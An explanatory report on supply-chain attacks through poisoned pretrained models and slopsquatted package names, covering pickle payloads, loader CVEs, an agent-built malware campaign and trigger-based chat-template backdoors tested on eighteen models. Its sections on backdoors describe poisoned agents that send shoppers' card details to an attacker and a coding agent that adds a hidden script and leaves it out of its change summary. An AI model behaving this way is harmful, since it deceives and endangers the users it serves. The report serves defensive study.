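# Poisoned pretrained models and hallucinated package names as supply-chain attacks

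## Model hubs, package registries and the two attacks

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker puts harmful code or data into a component and waits for other people to download it and build with it. Modern software offers many opportunities for this because programmers write only a small part of what they ship. Much of the rest comes from package registries, which are public indexes of other people's code that can be installed with one command. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm.

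People who build AI systems also reuse other people's work. Training a capable language model from scratch costs far more than most of them can spend, so they start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained and published for others to run or adapt. They usually find it on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models.

Two attacks exploit this. In one, the attacker publishes a poisoned model, which carries malicious code, hidden instructions or altered weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs). The other, called slopsquatting, exploits the fact that language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these hallucinated names and wait for someone to follow the model's advice and install it. The same method works with invented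 code repositories and web addresses.

### Installing a package

A Python developer who needs a library types `pip install` and a name. pip looks the name up on PyPI, picks a version, downloads it, and does the same for each package it depends on, and for their dependencies in turn. One typed name can bring in code from dozens of strangers. npm's installer works much the same way.

Anyone with a free account can publish on either registry, under almost any unclaimed name, and no reviewer reads the code before it goes live. Malicious releases do get caught, but only after publication. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* puts the usual delay for compromised releases at hours or days. By default, pip makes no checks against remote tampering, according to its *Secure installs* documentation. Users can switch on a mode in which pip compares each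 download with a previously recorded fingerprint, but a match only shows that the file has not changed since then, not that it was safe when the fingerprint was recorded.

npm is about to add a human check of a sort. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), from around January 2027 the access tokens that let automated systems skip two-factor authentication will no longer be enough to publish a package, and a person will have to approve the release. That person works for the publisher, though. The rule helps honest maintainers whose tokens get stolen and does nothing about a publisher who was malicious from the start.

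A Python package can run its publisher's code before the user imports it. PyPI hosts packages in two forms. A source distribution has to be built on the user's machine, which runs the publisher's build program with the user's permissions. Even `pip download` can trigger this, as Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* demonstrated, because pip may have to build a package to learn what it depends on. A wheel is a prebuilt zip file that the installer only unpacks, and scikit-build-core's *Build procedure* states that no code executes on install. But the attacker chooses which form to upload, so wheels protect only users who tell pip to refuse source distributions.

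Unpacked files can also run later, most obviously when a program imports the package. A package can also leave behind a text file ending in `.pth`, or a module with a reserved name, and Python will run the code in it every time Python starts, whether or not anyone imports the package. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes attacks that used each route. In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm, a library for calling language models, included a `.pth` file that sent cloud credentials to the attacker's server whenever the user ran any Python command. In April, two malicious releases of lightning, a framework for training models, started their payload in a background thread on import. Python's developers have since agreed to retire the executable lines in `.pth` files, but only Python 3.18 and later versions will ignore them.

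JavaScript developers were more exposed until July 2026. Nesbitt (2026), in *npm's defaults are bad*, pointed out that `npm install` let every package in the dependency tree run its own script, although very few packages need one. The attacker who compromised axios, a JavaScript library, exploited this. They published a clean helper package, released a version containing the payload eighteen hours later, and then made a compromised axios release depend on it, so that installing that release also installed the malware. Two rival installers, pnpm and Bun, already blocked such scripts by default.

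Version 12 of npm now blocks install scripts too, unless the developer has approved them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), it also no longer automatically fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. Git dependencies could previously run code even with install scripts switched off, by including a settings file that replaced the Git program. These protections apply only during installation, so a malicious npm package can still run when a program imports it.

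### Loading a pretrained model

A model on a hub is a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights. The others hold the configuration, the data for the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), often a chat template (a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives), and sometimes Python code. A developer typically names the model in one line of a program, and a library downloads the folder and assembles the model from it.

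MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, treats nearly all of these files as possible carriers of an attack. According to its entry on unsafe artifacts, an attack can start when the user loads the model, when the program that runs the model starts up, or when somebody sends it a request. Loading is the riskiest for the machine itself because some model files, especially those in Python's pickle format, can run code when a program opens them. A harmful chat template can work entirely through the software's intended features, so the attacker does not need a software flaw.

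An attacker can also alter a model's weights. This attack runs no foreign code, and the model loads and answers normally except on inputs the attacker has picked. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, call such backdoors nearly invisible to static analysis and code review, and say that models lack signing standards, audit trails and records of where they came from. They write for Trend Micro, which sells security products, but their point about code review hardly depends on trusting them, because a file of weights is an enormous list of numbers with no code to review.

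Model hubs do not necessarily block poisoned models. In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model to return a false fact and uploaded it to Hugging Face. MITRE ATLAS records this as an exercise.

### Typosquatting, dependency confusion and slopsquatting

Slopsquatting has two older relatives, both of which also depend on a developer's machine fetching the wrong thing under a plausible name.

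Typosquatting means registering a slight misspelling of a name people are looking for. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat* describes it as a phishing tactic with web domains, and it also works with packages. Suppose a developer wants numpy, the usual Python library for numerical work, but swaps two letters while typing. If an attacker has registered that misspelling, the developer gets the attacker's package. The attacker can guess likely typos from the keyboard layout.

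Dependency confusion does not require the user to make a mistake. Many companies keep internal packages on a private registry, and their installers check both that registry and the public one. In Andrew Nesbitt's example, an internal package is at version 1.2.0, an attacker publishes a package with the same name on npm at version 99.0.0, and an installer that picks the higher version takes the public one. The security researcher Alex Birsan showed in 2021 that this worked against more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and collected over $130,000 in rewards for reporting it. In the last week of 2022, somebody used the method maliciously against PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, by uploading a package to PyPI with the same name as `torchtriton`, one of PyTorch's own dependencies. For five days, pip installed the impostor for Linux users of PyTorch's pre-release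 version. According to MITRE ATLAS, the package exposed sensitive information from their machines.

Slopsquatting exploits package names that language models make up. The developer types the name correctly, and there is no genuine package for the installer to confuse it with. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models recommended installing a package called `huggingface-cli`. That is the name of a real command, but the package that provides it has a different name. Lanyado registered the invented package name with an empty package, but an attacker could have registered it first.

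The practical difference is how the attacker finds a name worth registering. Birsan had to search leaked configuration files and error messages for internal package names, one company at a time. A slopsquatter can ask a model ordinary programming questions and record any packages it suggests that do not exist.

Nesbitt has suggested that the two could merge. A model trained on leaked code might suggest a package name that exists only inside some company, and an attacker who had registered that name publicly would then be attacking that company without knowing it. To illustrate, Nesbitt asked a model to play a new developer at the payments company Stripe, and it produced plausible internal package names. The exchange does not show that Stripe has packages by those names. Nesbitt calls the idea speculative and knows of no case.

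The term "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. By Nesbitt's account, he and Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation were discussing registries' "404" logs, which record requests for packages that do not exist. Such logs would show which invented names developers were trying to install, and so which ones an attacker would most want to own. Nesbitt remarked that the attack needed a good name, Larson proposed "slopsquatting" (from "slop", slang for careless AI output, and "typosquatting"), and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. It spread quickly. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, explained the term on April 8, and four days later the programmer Simon Willison quoted Nesbitt's post, which called slopsquatting "the AI brother of typosquatting". Lanyado had described the attack two years before it got this name.

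### The entries in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS gives each technique a number and, since September 2025, a maturity label. Its *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

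| Entry | Stage of the attack | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058, in 2026 AML.T0115.001) | Resource development | Realized |
| Discover LLM Hallucinations (AML.T0062) | Discovery | Demonstrated |
| Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060) | Resource development | Demonstrated |

T0058, the MITRE ATLAS number for publishing poisoned models, is out of date but still appears. The *Publish Poisoned Models* page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, keeps the old wording, in which an attacker publishes a poisoned model, either new or a variant of an existing open model, in a public place such as a model registry. The July 2026 version of the ATLAS data file has no T0058. A broader entry, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, covers the same attack, with separate parts for datasets, models and agent tools. The part on models is more specific about where the harm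 can sit, including in weights, configurations, architecture and serialized code.

The two entries on hallucination describe consecutive steps. In the first, T0062, the attacker prompts language models and notes any packages, commands, web addresses, organisations or email addresses they mention that do not exist. In the second, T0060, the attacker creates a real version of one of them, and the attack proceeds once a victim interacts with it.

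The "Realized" label applies to the models entry as a whole, so a single incident with malicious code in a model file would earn it. It doesn't show that anyone has used altered weights against real victims. The same data file rates the takeover of a whole machine through malware in AI files as only "Feasible", which seems inconsistent. The entry on compromised AI software is also labeled "Realized" and mentions hallucinated names, but it covers ordinary package compromises like the PyTorch one too, so its label doesn't show that slopsquatting has been used in a real attack. The entry specific to slopsquatting is labeled only "Demonstrated", and MITRE ATLAS classifies its case study of hallucinated packages, based on work by the security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security, as an exercise.

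### What the attacker needs

Both attacks require only an account that can upload files. The attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's network, steal a password or find a software bug, because the victim downloads the file and runs it with the victim's own permissions. In the axios attack, by contrast, the malicious code had to go out in a release of a package that people already trusted.

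Much of supply-chain security consists of proving that a file comes from the owner of a name, with the help of two-factor authentication, signatures and fingerprints. In these attacks, the attacker owns the name, so a poisoned model or a slopsquatted package can pass all of those checks without any forgery. Defenders therefore have to focus on the choice of what to download, or on limiting what it can do afterwards.

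An attacker with an upload account still needs victims, and the two attacks get them in different ways. Somebody has to choose a poisoned model, usually from among many others that do the same job, so its publisher must make it attractive, for example with a familiar-looking name or a respectable number of downloads. A slopsquatter doesn't have to promote the package, because a language model that belongs to someone else, and that many developers already trust, recommends it. But the slopsquatter cannot decide which names the model invents and can only look for names that come up repeatedly, and a new version of the model may make all that work useless. According to MITRE ATLAS, different models have produced the same hallucinations, which reduces this risk because a name found with one model may also catch users of another.

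A team picking a model to build on will probably compare a few candidates, but a package name in the middle of forty lines of generated code gets a glance at best. Nesbitt observes that a developer who types an import statement is asserting that this is the package they want, whereas nobody asserts this when a language model writes the line. If a coding agent (a language model that can run commands on the user's machine) then installs the package by itself, nobody may look at the name at all.

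## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Loading a model can run a stranger's code, either through the file that holds the weights or through Python files stored beside it. Developers expect a package to contain code, but a model looks like data, a few gigabytes of numbers that another program reads.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk and loading them later. For years it was the usual format for PyTorch models.

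Pickle saves an object as a set of steps for rebuilding it, rather than storing only its contents and leaving the reading program to work out how to reassemble them. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python, which carries them out in order when the file is loaded. The machine keeps its working data on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed.

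Most of the instructions just put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gather the top few items into a list. But one kind takes the names of a module and an object inside it, imports the module, and puts the object on the stack. Another takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. Together they let a file call any function that Python can find on the machine, with any arguments.

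Pickle needs these instructions to rebuild objects it has no built-in way to make, such as tensors, the grids of numbers that store a model's weights. When PyTorch saves a tensor, it writes instructions to import PyTorch's own function for rebuilding tensors, put the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers on the stack, and call the function. Any programmer can do the same for a new type of object by giving it a special method that returns a function and the arguments to call it with.

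An attacker writes an object whose method returns a function that passes commands to the operating system, along with the command to run. When the attacker saves this object, the file records only the function's name and the argument, so the attack works even if the victim has none of the attacker's own code. When the victim loads the file, Python imports and calls the function, which runs the command with the victim's permissions. The attacker can put these few instructions before genuine weights, so that the victim also gets a working model and has little reason to suspect an attack.

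Inspecting the loaded object doesn't help, because the command has already run by then. Even a broken file can run a command, because Python carries out the instructions as it reads them and may reach the command before the error. Python's developers warn in the documentation that people should unpickle only data they trust, but this advice is hard to follow on a site where anyone can upload files.

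### Malicious pickles on Hugging Face

People have been uploading such files for years. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when somebody loaded them. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, and JFrog described only 10 as "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article reposted by HITB (2024).

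*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reported that about 95% of the models JFrog flagged used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, another framework whose files can carry Python code. Around a fifth of the flagged models opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. One of these, since deleted, was an otherwise ordinary PyTorch model with the reverse-shell code inserted using pickle.

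Security companies later found similar attacks. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two models, discovered by ReversingLabs, that also opened reverse shells. Rapid7 found attackers using PyTorch model files ending in `.pth` to deliver remote access trojans, programs that give an attacker lasting control of a computer. Python also automatically runs startup files ending in `.pth`, but these are unrelated to PyTorch model files.

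### Python files that come with the model

The second route does not require pickle. Most people load language models with transformers, a Python library that Hugging Face maintains. The model's folder contains a configuration file, `config.json`, which describes the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they fit together. Transformers already includes the code for well-known architectures such as Llama, so the configuration only has to name the architecture.

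Hugging Face's transformers library lets researchers share a model with a new architecture before the library supports it. They put Python files in the model's repository and add an `auto_map` entry to the configuration that points to those files. If the user permits it, the library downloads and imports the files. Importing a Python file runs it, so the researcher's code can do whatever the user could do.

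The user allows a model's custom code to run by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The name is slightly misleading, because the code comes from a remote source but runs on the user's own machine. The setting is off by default, so a model that needs custom code fails to load unless the user turns it on.

A user who turns on this switch to run forty lines that define an unusual layer also permits anything else in those files. No setting lets the code define the model while blocking its access to the user's passwords. A cautious user can read the files first, but the repository's owner can change them afterwards, so the user also has to pin the exact version they read.

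### Safer formats and loaders

The cleanest defense against malicious pickles is a format that contains no instructions, such as safetensors. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and everything after it is raw numbers. Loading the file therefore doesn't run code from it, unless an attacker exploits a bug in the program that reads it.

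But safetensors only stops the weights file from running code. A repository can contain a safe safetensors file and a malicious Python file, and the Python file runs first. The format also doesn't protect against altered weights.

Anyone who converts a stranger's old model to the new format takes the risk that the conversion is meant to remove, because the converter has to open the pickle file to read the weights. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts models for its users. According to TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*, the security company HiddenLayer found a way to abuse the tool to hijack other people's models.

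PyTorch's developers instead kept the pickle format but restricted what the loader will do with it. In weights-only mode, PyTorch uses its own reader instead of Python's. This reader stops with an error if it finds an instruction to import anything that isn't on a short list of functions that genuine weights need. The mode began as an option that few people had reason to know about, but it has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

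In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434 (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws), which let a crafted model file run code even when the user had explicitly asked for weights-only loading, so turning on that setting gave users little protection. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6 fixed it. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* gives its official severity as 9.8 out of 10.

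Users can still turn off weights-only loading. Older model files sometimes contain extra objects, such as training settings, that aren't on the list of permitted names. Loading these files causes an error, and the quickest way past it is to turn the protection off. Weights-only loading also doesn't protect models saved as pickles by other Python libraries. Many users of scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler kinds of machine learning, still save their models this way.

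A user with safetensors or a current version of PyTorch can therefore be fairly confident that loading the weights won't run code. Only the remote-code switch protects against code in the rest of the model folder, and security researchers bypassed it several times in 2026.

### A configuration field that fetched code

Pluto Security found CVE-2026-4372 by tracing how the transformers library handles each part of a downloaded configuration file. The attack relied on three of its features, none of which looks alarming on its own.

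When the transformers library reads `config.json`, it copies the file's fields onto a Python object. It had no list of permitted fields, so an untrusted file could also set internal fields that only the library's own code was supposed to set.

One of those internal fields controls how the model computes attention, the operation that relates each word of a text to the others. Several methods give much the same result at different speeds. Since version 4.50.0, released in March 2025, transformers has been able to download faster ones, known as kernels, from Hugging Face. If the field contained text in the form "owner/repository", the library treated it as the address of a kernel.

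The library then downloaded and imported the Python package at that address without prompting the user or checking the remote-code switch, which applied only to the Python files that define a model.

An attacker needed two repositories, one with the harmful code and one with a plausible model whose configuration had a single extra line. Anyone who loaded the model in the ordinary way, with remote code switched off, ran the attacker's program. The transformers developers had seen part of the danger. Their code discarded the public version of the attention setting when reading a configuration and the internal version when writing one, but it didn't discard the internal version when reading, which was the step the attack relied on.

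Pluto Security reports that the vulnerability affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42943 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. The narrower range is more credible because Pluto Security traced the vulnerable path to a specific code change released in version 4.56.0 in August 2025. Version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, fixes the vulnerability. It blocks the internal field and a similar one, and it requires the user to allow remote code before it loads any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones protects only against dangers that someone has anticipated.

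Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix. That number is much too large as an estimate of exposure, because the attack also required the `kernels` package, which had only about 1.7 million downloads over the same period. Pluto Security argues that this extra requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because machines with `kernels` tend to be expensive and hold cloud credentials and private data. That is a fair point about who was exposed, but the requirement still reduced the risk, since `kernels` had less than a hundredth as many downloads. Download counts also differ from the number of people exposed, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

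Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of Pluto Security's report, even though an automated triage system closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated issue. Telling users took much longer. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in one item about kernels, without a severity or CVE number. The CVE record appeared on May 24, 81 days after the fix. Around that time, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs.

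### Checks in the wrong place

A second flaw in transformers, CVE-2026-5241, concerned LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two pictures. A LightGlue model contains another model, which transformers also has to load. According to *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) in OSV, a public database of software flaws, the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` for that inner model from the downloaded configuration file rather than from the user. An attacker could therefore allow the model's code to run without the user's consent. OSV lists 5.2.0 as the only affected version and gives no fixed version.

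Hugging Face's diffusers library, which runs image generators, had several related flaws of this kind. Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of the security company Zafran published them in July 2026. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) puts the library's installs at about 200,000 a day. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the flaws all arose because diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. An attacker only had to make the loader find code that the check had missed.

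CVE-2026-44827 in diffusers let an attacker run code on the machine of anyone who loaded a model, by putting a file named `None.py` in the model's repository. Diffusers lets users choose a custom pipeline, which is a Python file that runs the steps of image generation. If a user didn't choose one, the library still built a file name from the empty setting. Python writes an empty value as "None", so the loader looked for `None.py`. The check followed a different path through the code and ignored that file.

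CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition. The library sent two requests to Hugging Face, one for the configuration that it checked and a second for the files that it loaded. If an attacker changed the configuration between the requests, the library checked the harmless version but loaded the malicious one. Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first download, so it was impractical against a chosen victim. But the owner of a popular repository could briefly publish the malicious version, change it back, and compromise users who happened to be downloading at that moment.

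CVE-2026-44513 covers three more variants, one of which skipped the check when the user loaded a copy of the repository already on disk.

| Flaw | Affected versions | How the repository got its code to run | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier | Crafted weights file | 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with `kernels` | Internal configuration field that fetches a kernel | 5.3.0 |
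| CVE-2026-5241 | transformers 5.2.0 | Configuration that overrides the user's refusal | None listed |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | File with a name the check ignored | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Change between the check and the download | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Three variants, one using a local copy | 0.38.0 |

Action1's *CVE-2026-44827* confirms the range for diffusers. Hugging Face released version 0.38.0 on May 1, 2026, about six weeks after Zafran reported the first two flaws. The release moved the check to the step that loads the code. The check should have been there from the start, because at that step it doesn't rely on assumptions about how the code got there. Mascellino notes that Zafran also reported a parallel flaw in transformers, which Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged by late July.

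Researchers, not victims, reported these flaws. For its example of a real attack through Hugging Face, Pluto Security had to use one in which victims ran a script by hand. This is somewhat reassuring, but victims would also be slow to report an attack that gives no warning and leaves no unusual log entry.

Upgrading fixes only the flaws in the table. Pluto Security recommends that users treat loading a model as running a program, whatever the settings, and do it in an isolated container that holds no passwords and can't open outside connections. This takes more work than changing a setting, but it would have limited the damage from every flaw in the table, and it doesn't depend on anyone having found the flaw first.

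### The ARTEX campaign of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a model named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which suggested a fine-tuned version of one of Meta's small Llama models. It contained a program for stealing credentials. JFrog analysed the model and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it.

The agent was part of ARTEX, a program for testing the security of computer systems. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026. The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. A planning agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools, recording what they find in a shared graph. ARTEX can use various language models and needs little attention once started. It was intended for authorised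 testing, but within weeks of its release criminals were using it for real intrusions.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) sets out JFrog's findings. The fake Llama had three ways to run the same payload:

- The `auto_map` entry in its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user had allowed remote code.
- Two pickle files carried the payload in place of weights, one of them in an older PyTorch format.
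- The chat template contained code meant to break out of the restricted environment in which transformers processes templates.

Most of this would have failed on an up-to-date machine. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickles by default, and the restrictions in transformers stop the template, although some other server software processes templates without them. That leaves the Python files, which were poorly disguised. The transformers library already includes the code for Llama, so an ordinary adapted Llama doesn't need remote code, and a request for it should make a user suspicious.

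Once running, the payload read the environment variables of its own process and of the container's first process, where operators often put passwords and access keys. It also looked for a Kubernetes token, which a program uses to identify itself to the system that manages a cluster of machines, and recorded details of the computer, its network routes and its graphics processors. It then sent everything to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using an access token stored in the payload. A machine that downloads models regularly connects to Hugging Face, so the traffic would hardly stand out.

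The payload first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, when the agent tested it on the machine where it had been made. The payload collected the agent's own secrets, including its OpenAI key, database password and task list, and posted them to Hugging Face. From this leak, JFrog learned that the agent belonged to ARTEX and ran on GPT-5.4, which it accessed through a reseller. JFrog also learned that the same operation was running a phishing server and a pool of relays to disguise its traffic, but has not identified the person in charge.

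The account next published nine malformed repositories to test how a loader handled tokenizer files. Five hours after the first model, and under a new name, it published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This repository had no weights, so there was no pickle for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The attack didn't need weights, because the malicious Python files run before the library tries to load any.

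A person looking for a model would have little use for an empty one, and the second payload suggests a different kind of victim. It searched for a particular folder of models, Hugging Face's download cache, and the settings of three specific database and messaging programs. ThreatRoundup takes this as a sign that the attacker had one model-serving platform in mind. A service that automatically loads any repository a customer names would run the code without anyone checking whether the model was any good.

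Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day: the two models, the nine probes, and two that appear from their names to have been for stolen data. JFrog found no data from a real victim, and there is no evidence from the campaign that anyone was deceived. The campaign is good evidence that an agent can produce a working poisoned model and revise its approach within hours.

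ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not write to it. Few of these servers need to upload anything, and the rule would have kept the stolen data on the victim's machine even if the payload ran, because the payload had nowhere else to send it.

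## Instructions and programs hidden in chat templates and model files

A chat template controls the text that the model reads, so it can do harm even without breaking out of its restricted environment, which the template in the ARTEX model tried to do.

### What a chat template does

A language model only continues a piece of text. It was trained on conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that show who is speaking. The chat template puts the conversation into this layout before every reply. It is usually written in Jinja2, a small templating language.

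NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* gives a harmless example of a chat template from Gemma 4, a Google model. When the user types "Hi there!", the template puts an opening marker, the word "user" and a line break before the message, and a closing marker after it. It then opens a second turn with the word "model", and the model writes its reply from there. Another model, LFM2, uses different markers and the word "assistant", so a template written for one model may not suit another.

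Jinja2 also has conditions and loops, which developers use to describe tools to a model or to switch its reasoning on and off. A template can also insert a system message, an instruction that the model treats as coming from whoever runs it. If somebody adds a line to the template that inserts "Answer in rhyme", a user who types "Hi there!" will see only that message in the chat window, but the reply will rhyme. The model's weights are unchanged, so checking them would not reveal the change to the template.

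An attacker can make a template insert an instruction only when the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. When the phrase appears, their template puts the attacker's instruction before everything else the model reads, including the operator's system message. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. Filters that screen users' messages for malicious instructions don't catch this, because the template adds the instruction after the filters have run.

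Restrictions that prevent a template from running code don't stop it from adding text. According to JFrog, llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running language models, has been safe from code in templates since version 0.2.72, but it would still pass an added instruction to the model.

### Unread bytes in a GGUF file

Companies that release open models usually publish the full-size weights. Volunteers then convert them to GGUF, a single-file format common on personal computers, and store the numbers less precisely so that the model fits. Many people who run a model at home therefore get it from a stranger, even when a well-known company trained it. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026.

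A GGUF file begins with a short header, followed by a table of settings that includes the chat template. A second table lists each tensor's type, shape and position. The weights come last, after some padding.

The loader uses the tensor table to find the model's weights and ignores anything the table doesn't list. Suppose the weights start at byte 10 million and the last tensor ends 5 billion bytes later, at byte 5.01 billion. If the file is 5.02 billion bytes long, the last 10 million bytes could hold a complete program, and the model would still load and answer normally.

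Safetensors files have no room for extra data because their loader rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly, as Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. But models in that format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so they can still carry hidden instructions.

EvilModel, published in 2021, hid malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights, where a change barely affects each number's value. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) lists other places in GGUF files where Düzgün has since tried hiding programs. One is the padding before the weights, which an attacker can stretch to several megabytes. Another is a block of weights stored as whole numbers that share a multiplier. If the multiplier is zero, every weight in the block is zero whatever the whole numbers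 are, so an attacker can store anything in them.

A program hidden in any of these places runs only if something copies it out of the model file and starts it.

### Pillar Security's demonstration

Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security publicised the template attack in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described an altered copy of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The copy told jokes and answered general questions as usual, but when a user asked for a web page, the template added an instruction to include a malicious script. Phi-4-mini needs a custom template to use tools, so an unfamiliar one might not raise suspicion.

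Reading the template on Hugging Face's website was not a reliable way to spot a poisoned one either. A repository often holds the same model at several levels of precision, each in its own GGUF file with its own template, and the site showed only the template from the first file. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and poisoned ones in the rest.

Hugging Face replied that the issue was how its site displayed templates, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models at home, said users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Pillar Security sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious. However, neither company disputed that the method worked.

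### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel then joined researchers at Fujitsu to test how well the attack worked on eighteen other models, from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the clean template and the poisoned one, with and without the trigger phrase, to see whether the phrase or the altered template had an effect by itself.

In the first test, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions under each condition. With both the poisoned template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed it by less than two percentage points. One model normally answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a priest. With the trigger, it said a medical doctor, an answer that a reader who didn't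 already know the facts would have no reason to doubt.

In the second test, users asked for references "if relevant", and the hidden instruction was to include a link the attacker chose. The models included a visible link in 90% of answers, a link hidden in a web page comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. No model did so without both the trigger and the poisoned template. The paper's abstract reports success above 80%, which is true of the first two kinds of link but not the encoded one.

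| Model | Correct answers, clean template | Correct answers, attack | Visible link added, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72% | 19% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93% | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% | 4% | 100% |
| Average of all 18 | 90% | 15% | 90% |

Fogel and colleagues suggest that the better a model follows instructions, the better the attack works. The Llama models fit this pattern. Qwen3 4B is harder to explain, since it added the link every time but still answered two thirds of the questions correctly. The researchers say they haven't established causation.

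The program used to run the model made little difference. When the tests were repeated on three of the models, the results differed by less than 5% on average across llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. This is expected because all four process the template before the model receives any input.

The researchers also uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, where they passed its automatic security scans, and later removed them.

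### Hidden instructions to agents

A hidden instruction is more dangerous if the model can act on it. Fogel and colleagues ran browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, with a poisoned model and told the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the text of the checkout page, so the user didn't have to type anything special. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and test card details to the researchers' server, then filled in the form and completed the order normally. In three other trials, which never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

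They also poisoned a model for OpenHands, an agent that writes software. When a developer asked the agent to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also added a script loaded from the attacker's address. Its summary of the changes did not mention the script. The script would have run for anyone who later opened the application, even if they had never downloaded a model.

These demonstrations used only a handful of trials. Two standard test suites for agents give a better idea of how often the attack succeeds:

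- On AgentDojo, GPT-OSS 20B carried out the attacker's task in 69% of cases, Mistral 8B in 61%, and Qwen3 8B in 19%.
- On Agent Security Bench, the figures were 34%, 83% and 16%. But GPT-OSS 20B already chose the attacker's tool in 17% of cases with a clean template, and Qwen3 8B in 6%.

The attack did not work reliably on every model. Qwen3 8B rarely refused the instruction. More often, it worked on the user's task and not the attacker's, or ran out of space while still reasoning.

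The paper's claim that the attack bypassed every defence in the two suites is slightly too strong. One defence, instructional prevention, cut the attack's success rate on Mistral 8B from 83% to 36%, but it is impractical because it also stopped the model from completing any ordinary task.

### The search for real attacks

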